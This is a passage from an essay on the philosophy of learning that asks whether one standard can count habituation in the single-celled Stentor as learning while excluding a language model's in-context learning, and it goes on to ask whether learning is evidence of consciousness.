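Suppose this method worked perfectly for a large model. A user teaches the model arbitrary labels with examples, and an engineer then writes the patch into the weights and deletes the examples. The model gives the same answers before and after. If learning requires changed weights, the model learned the labels only when the engineer wrote the patch, even though the patch didn't change what the model could do with them.

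The engineer's work does extend the labels' effect from one conversation to every conversation that uses those weights. This difference in duration and reach is important, and it may matter most to anyone who wants a model to improve with use. But it gives no reason to think that a change of state cannot be learning, and a biologist who accepts habituation in Stentor as learning has already accepted that it can be.

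## Whether one standard can admit the cell and exclude the model

A biologist who counts Stentor's habituation as learning may want to deny that a frozen language model learns from its prompt. According to the consistency argument, no single standard supports both judgments, because any standard lenient enough to include Stentor also includes a transformer with examples in its context. Such a standard might also include the capacitor circuit that Smart and colleagues designed.

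### Where the argument works

The argument assumes that standards for learning run along one scale from lenient to strict. The experimental tests don't line up that way.

| Test | Stentor | Transformer with a prompt | Capacitor circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past stimuli change later responses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The response to a repeated stimulus declines, then recovers | Yes | Not shown | Yes, in simulation |
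| The change depends on which events came together | Not shown | Yes | No |
| A second series works faster than incomplete recovery can explain | Yes, for some hours | Untested within one context, no after clearing | No |

If "learning" means habituation, we can therefore count Stentor as a learner and exclude an ordinary transformer without contradiction, but we would also have to count the circuit. If it means conditioning, we have to count the transformer and exclude Stentor until someone runs an unpaired control.

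The argument is stronger against a general definition, such as the persistent and adaptive change in behaviour that Gershman and colleagues describe. Past stimulation caused both Stentor's falling response and a model's use of new labels, and fatigue doesn't explain either change. Separating them requires a further condition. To be useful, that condition needs a reason other than the wish to exclude language models, so simply requiring cytoplasm isn't enough. It also shouldn't rule out clear cases of learning in animals.

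### Benefit to the learner

Jennings required a change in behaviour to benefit the animal so that fatigue would not count as memory. A tired animal also behaves differently because of its past, but the change does not make its behaviour better suited to its situation. Jennings thought that comparing the changes in Stentor with learning would have been out of place if they had been haphazard.

Pamela Lyon of Flinders University includes benefit to the organism in her definition of cognition. In *The cognitive cell*, she defines it as the mechanisms by which an organism becomes familiar with its environment, values it and interacts with it to meet "existential goals", above all survival, growth and reproduction. Enactivists, who hold that cognition depends on a living body, have a similar view. According to *Cognition from life*, they consider a system cognitive if its behaviour sustains its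 existence.

Habituation plausibly benefits Stentor. A contracted cell can't feed, and it takes roughly 45 seconds to stretch out again. If the dish is tapped once a minute, a cell that contracted every time could lose up to three quarters of its feeding time. Still, the experimenters counted contractions, not food or offspring, so the benefit is an inference.

The condition is too strict, because animals also learn things that harm them. A rat can learn to press a lever for a drug that ruins its health, and this still counts as learning. A defender can reply that the benefit need only be typical, so that learning is a change produced by a mechanism that exists because such changes have usually helped. But the transformer arguably meets this version of the condition too, since training kept the weights that predicted text better, and the heads that copy and match earlier examples are there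 because they improved prediction.

The model gets no benefit of its own from giving the right label, which does nothing to preserve its weights. Developers do keep useful models in service, much as farmers keep useful sheepdogs, but a sheepdog's life can go well or badly for the dog. If a benefit has to make a life go better for the one living it, the condition excludes the model only because the model isn't alive.

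### A living individual

Many definitions apply only to living things, with no argument for the restriction. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, for example, defines cognition as the process by which an organism acquires, transforms, stores and uses information to regulate its behaviour and its interactions with the environment. If we replace "an organism" with "a system", the definition fits a prompted transformer fairly well.

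Learning seems to need a learner, which is one good reason to reserve the word for the cell. A membrane separates the Stentor that received the taps from the one next to it. With a language model, the learner might be the weights, the weights plus one conversation's cache, or the whole chatbot, and the same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once.

The philosopher Fred Keijzer makes the condition more specific with the word "cobolism", which he coined for the ways a living system uses structures, processes and outside events to maintain its own metabolism. He proposes cobolism as the proper subject of cognitive science, for bacteria and people alike. *Levels and Norm-Development* gives the related enactive account, in which an organism is a network of interdependent processes that continually rebuild the network under conditions where it could fail. By contrast, a language model's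 saved key-value cache stays the same without any such activity.

*Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* raises an objection from within cognitive science. It accepts that mind and life may form a continuum, but argues that equating them rules out artificial cognition merely because machines have the wrong biological set-up. Building artificial cognitive systems has long been one of the field's aims, and a definition seems a poor way to find out whether that is possible.

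The condition also fits awkwardly with the history of habituation, because the first list of hallmarks came largely from spinal reflexes, and a spinal cord is not a self-maintaining individual. Gershman and colleagues cite work suggesting that when an animal learns to blink at a signal that precedes a puff of air, a single type of neuron in the cerebellum, the Purkinje cell, stores the time between the two. If we say that the cat or the rabbit learns by means of these parts, then a person who uses a language model might also learn by means of it, and we can no longer use the condition to decide what to say about the model.

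Suppose biologists put purified Stentor receptors into an artificial droplet that has no metabolism, and the droplet's response to taps declines and recovers just as the cell's does. The life condition implies that only the cell has habituated, although both responses changed in the same way. Requiring life clearly separates the cell from the language model, and it is a sensible boundary for a branch of biology, but it doesn't explain why the same change is learning in one case and not in the other.

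### Open-ended learning

A different way to raise the standard is to ask how much a system can learn. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka proposed "unlimited associative learning" as a sign that evolution has produced conscious animals. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five features that set it apart from simpler conditioning:

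- The signal can be a compound, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a certain smell.
- The signal can be new to the animal, with no built-in or previously learned significance.
- Conditioning can be second-order, so that one learned signal becomes the basis for learning another.
- The animal can bridge a gap between the end of the signal and the event it predicts (trace conditioning).
- The animal can quickly revise the value of a stimulus or action when circumstances change.

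"Unlimited" means that no animal could live long enough to form all the associations open to it. Many of these associations involve compounds, which are combinations of features. An animal that can detect 20 features has 20 possible signals if it can learn only about single features, but more than a million (2²⁰ − 1) if it can learn about any combination of them.

Ginsburg and Jablonka think most vertebrates have this capacity, along with octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honey bees and fruit flies. This is a conjecture, because researchers have tested the features separately. As of 2020, nobody had directly tested even a rat for second-order trace conditioning with compound signals.

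No experiment on single cells comes close to showing the whole list. In the best-controlled one, *Paramecium* responded to one vibration that had been paired with a shock. Requiring open-endedness would therefore exclude the cell. It would also be too strict as a threshold for learning in general, and Ginsburg and Jablonka don't use it as one. They doubt that the sea slug *Aplysia* meets it, but they still regard what *Aplysia* does as a limited kind of associative learning.

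A language model does better than Stentor. When a current model follows an unfamiliar computer program, it must handle made-up names whose meanings depend on combinations of other names, some defined hundreds of lines earlier and changed several times since. The task includes fair counterparts of the first four features and part of the fifth. It lacks the fifth feature's other part, value, because nothing in the program is good or bad for the model. A condition meant to exclude the model would therefore exclude Stentor much more decisively.

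Birch and colleagues allow that people might build AI systems capable of unlimited associative learning that lack most or all of the usual signs of consciousness. They answer that such systems would owe the capacity to the conscious organisms that designed them, and so would not count against the idea that the capacity first *evolved* together with consciousness. They compare these systems to computer viruses, which can replicate in open-ended ways but would not exist if living things had not evolved first. This answer protects their evolutionary claim, but it doesn't support the idea that artificial learning isn't learning, because a computer virus really does copy itself, despite its origin.

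### The system's own history

One natural requirement is that a system learn from its own history rather than from text that somebody supplies. Stentor normally stops responding to taps because someone has tapped it. But a user can paste in a record of a conversation that never took place, and the model will continue as if it had.

But researchers can also produce the effects of training in an organism that was never trained. Untrained slime moulds became tolerant of salt just by absorbing it or by fusing with trained ones. We can say that these untrained slime moulds had not learned anything, whether or not the trained ones had.

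The same distinction applies among language models. Suppose a model tries a tool four times during a task, and the tool fails each time. A second model receives a forged record of the same four failures. If the two texts match token for token, the caches are identical and no test of the models' later behaviour could tell them apart. But the failures are part of only the first model's history, and its actions helped cause them. The condition therefore excludes some behaviour in both models and slime moulds, but it does not separate models from organisms.

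Worked examples that an experimenter writes in advance are a harder case, because the model takes no part in producing them. But people also learn from written examples, including accounts of things that happened to somebody else. The difference is that people still know what they read after they close the book. Someone who objects to supplied text for this reason is asking for learning that persists after the context is removed.

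### The dispute over basal cognition

The philosopher Fred Adams avoids the inconsistency by refusing to admit the cell. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo quote his 2018 argument and reply to it in *Are plants cognitive?*. Adams compared plants to a garage door that stops closing when a sensor detects an obstacle, since information controls the door without the door thinking. He argued that "learn" can't mean the same thing to a plant scientist as to someone who studies animals, and that plants and bacteria lack cognition because they lack beliefs and concepts, which can be true or false of the world.

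He argues in part that what people call learning in plants is really genetic change over generations, but the mimosa plants that stopped folding, for whatever reason, changed within weeks, and so did the peas if they changed at all. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo also reply that plants, unlike the garage door, combine more than 20 kinds of information about their surroundings. For instance, roots that normally grow downwards will curve up and away from salty ground before they reach it. But they concede that such behaviour might follow a simple rule in which enough salt overrides gravity. They also relied on the pea experiment, which looked much stronger before Markel tried to replicate it.

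Their better reply is that requiring concepts could exclude most animals and assumes that one theory of cognition is true. The requirement also might not exclude a language model, since a transformer that sorts new remarks into complaints and compliments more plausibly has something like a concept than Stentor does. Adams could answer that the model's representations get their meaning from the people who wrote the training text. He and Kenneth Aizawa had argued in other work that cognition requires representations whose meaning is not derived in this way. That standard would consistently exclude both the cell and the model.

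Supporters of basal cognition reply that sceptics like Adams measure everything against people. Lyon points out that biologists don't treat respiration this way. They followed the evidence from breathing down to a chemical process that all cells share, and she thinks they should study memory and learning the same way. In 2015 she noted that nobody seemed to be looking in bacteria for a counterpart of CaMKII, the memory-related enzyme whose relatives Rajan and colleagues later found in Stentor.

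Shared ancestry would give biologists a principled reason to group the cell with animals and exclude the transformer. If Stentor and people inherited the same learning machinery from a common ancestor, their learning would be the same trait, just as a bat's wing and a human arm are both forelimbs. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims urge researchers to distinguish such inherited similarities from those that evolved independently. However, shared ancestry can't be a condition for learning in general. According to Ginsburg and Jablonka, unlimited associative learning evolved three separate times, in vertebrates, arthropods and the octopus group, and octopuses still count as learners even though they evolved the ability separately.

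Levin's reply, in *Bioelectric networks*, is that every person began as a single egg cell and acquired a mind gradually, so there is a continuous path from chemistry to thought. This is a good reason to doubt that a sharp line exists. But it doesn't show that the egg already has a little of every adult capacity, just as an oak's gradual growth doesn't show that the acorn has a little bark.

### Kinds of learning

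The dispute looks less urgent if there are several kinds of learning. Lyon distinguishes a broad, biological sense of the word, which covers any change of behaviour that depends on experience, from a narrow, human-centred sense, which requires classical conditioning or the ability to change the rules that govern behaviour. Stentor, the transformer and the circuit all learn in the broad sense if "experience" means past input. For the narrow sense, there is fairly good evidence of conditioning in Paramecium but not yet in Stentor.

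The philosopher Colin Allen argues that "cognition" is too general a term to be worth defining precisely. *Is Empiricism Empirically False?* makes a similar point about "life", which biologists use perfectly well without an agreed definition. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims add the example of "development". Embryologists worried in the 1950s about how to define it, but they worried less as experiments produced results, and research on how development evolves went ahead without a settled definition.

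Basal cognition researchers already work this way to some extent. *Reframing cognition* (2021) offers only a working definition and treats memory, learning, decision-making and the rest as capacities that scientists can study fairly independently. In *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, Lee suggests that thinking about plants in cognitive terms may be valuable mainly because it directs research towards particular abilities and their causes.

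This does let the circuit in as something that habituates, and a sceptic may complain that it lets everything in. But the description is limited and testable. It implies that the output will fall with repeated pulses and return after a pause, and it implies nothing about whether the circuit can link two events. Saying that a transformer forms associations from its prompt likewise doesn't imply that it habituates. The mistake is to show that a system learns in one sense and then draw conclusions that need another, as when a headline writer goes from habituation in a cell to intelligence.

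Without a general threshold, we can no longer answer "does it learn?" with yes or no. This matters little for most scientific purposes, but anyone writing a rule or contract about systems that learn will need a cut-off, and will have to choose it for that purpose.

### From learning to experience

People often care whether cells or models learn because they suspect that learning is a sign of a mind, but that inference needs an extra premise. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book, cites research on subliminal fear conditioning, in which people acquire a fear response to stimuli they do not consciously perceive. If people can learn without being aware of the stimulus, a cell's learning alone can't show that it is aware of anything.

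Some biologists believe that cells have experiences. In *The CBC theory and its entailments* (2023), Reber, Miller and colleagues, including the plant cell biologist František Baluška, hold that life and sentience go together, so every living thing is conscious and self-aware. On their view, consciousness doesn't depend on learning, so a bacterium that had never learned anything would still be conscious because it is alive.

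According to *Neurobiological emergentism*, those who think single cells are conscious argue mainly that consciousness could not have arisen naturally at some point between bacteria and animals, so it must have been present from the start. But we often can't say exactly when a trait such as flight began, and we don't conclude that it was always there. *Neurobiological emergentism* itself holds that single cells sense their surroundings without feeling anything.

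In *Debunking a myth*, Jon Mallatt, Lincoln Taiz and their colleagues object that Reber and Baluška offer a false choice between robotic reflexes and conscious action, because a cell's chemistry can adjust to circumstances in complicated ways without any conscious experience. They accept that cells are capable of non-associative learning but deny that this reflects consciousness. In *Cell consciousness*, Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) add that the arguments for consciousness in all cells either lack evidence or conflict with established facts.

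Bennett (2023), in *Cognition is not evidence of sentience*, claims that no amount of evidence for cognitive abilities in plants would be evidence that they feel. That seems too strong. If certain abilities occur only in animals that we have other reasons to think are conscious, finding the same abilities in a plant should be some evidence that it feels.

Impressions are a weaker guide. Money (2026), in *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution*, quotes Jennings's remark that if an amoeba were a large animal, we would credit it with pleasure, pain, hunger and desire as readily as we credit a dog. Money thinks recent work has strengthened this impression. Jennings believed that no observation could settle whether an amoeba feels anything, though he thought treating it as a hunter might help predict its behavior. Treating a chatbot as a person with intentions can also help predict its replies. But the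 impression that a chatbot has feelings is even weaker evidence than it is for the amoeba, because the model learned to write from people describing their own feelings.

Birch and colleagues propose unlimited associative learning as a marker of consciousness. They argue that it requires a set of capacities that most researchers would accept as enough, together, for experience, including selective attention, the binding of separate features into one object, a system of evaluation, and a distinction between self and other. As far as anyone knows, Stentor's habituation requires none of these. But Birch and colleagues intend the marker to identify conscious animals, not to rule any out, so failing the test would not show that Stentor lacks experience. They also claim that the capacities are sufficient only in living organisms, so even if a language model showed all of them, including some counterpart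 of evaluation, whether it has experience would remain an open question.
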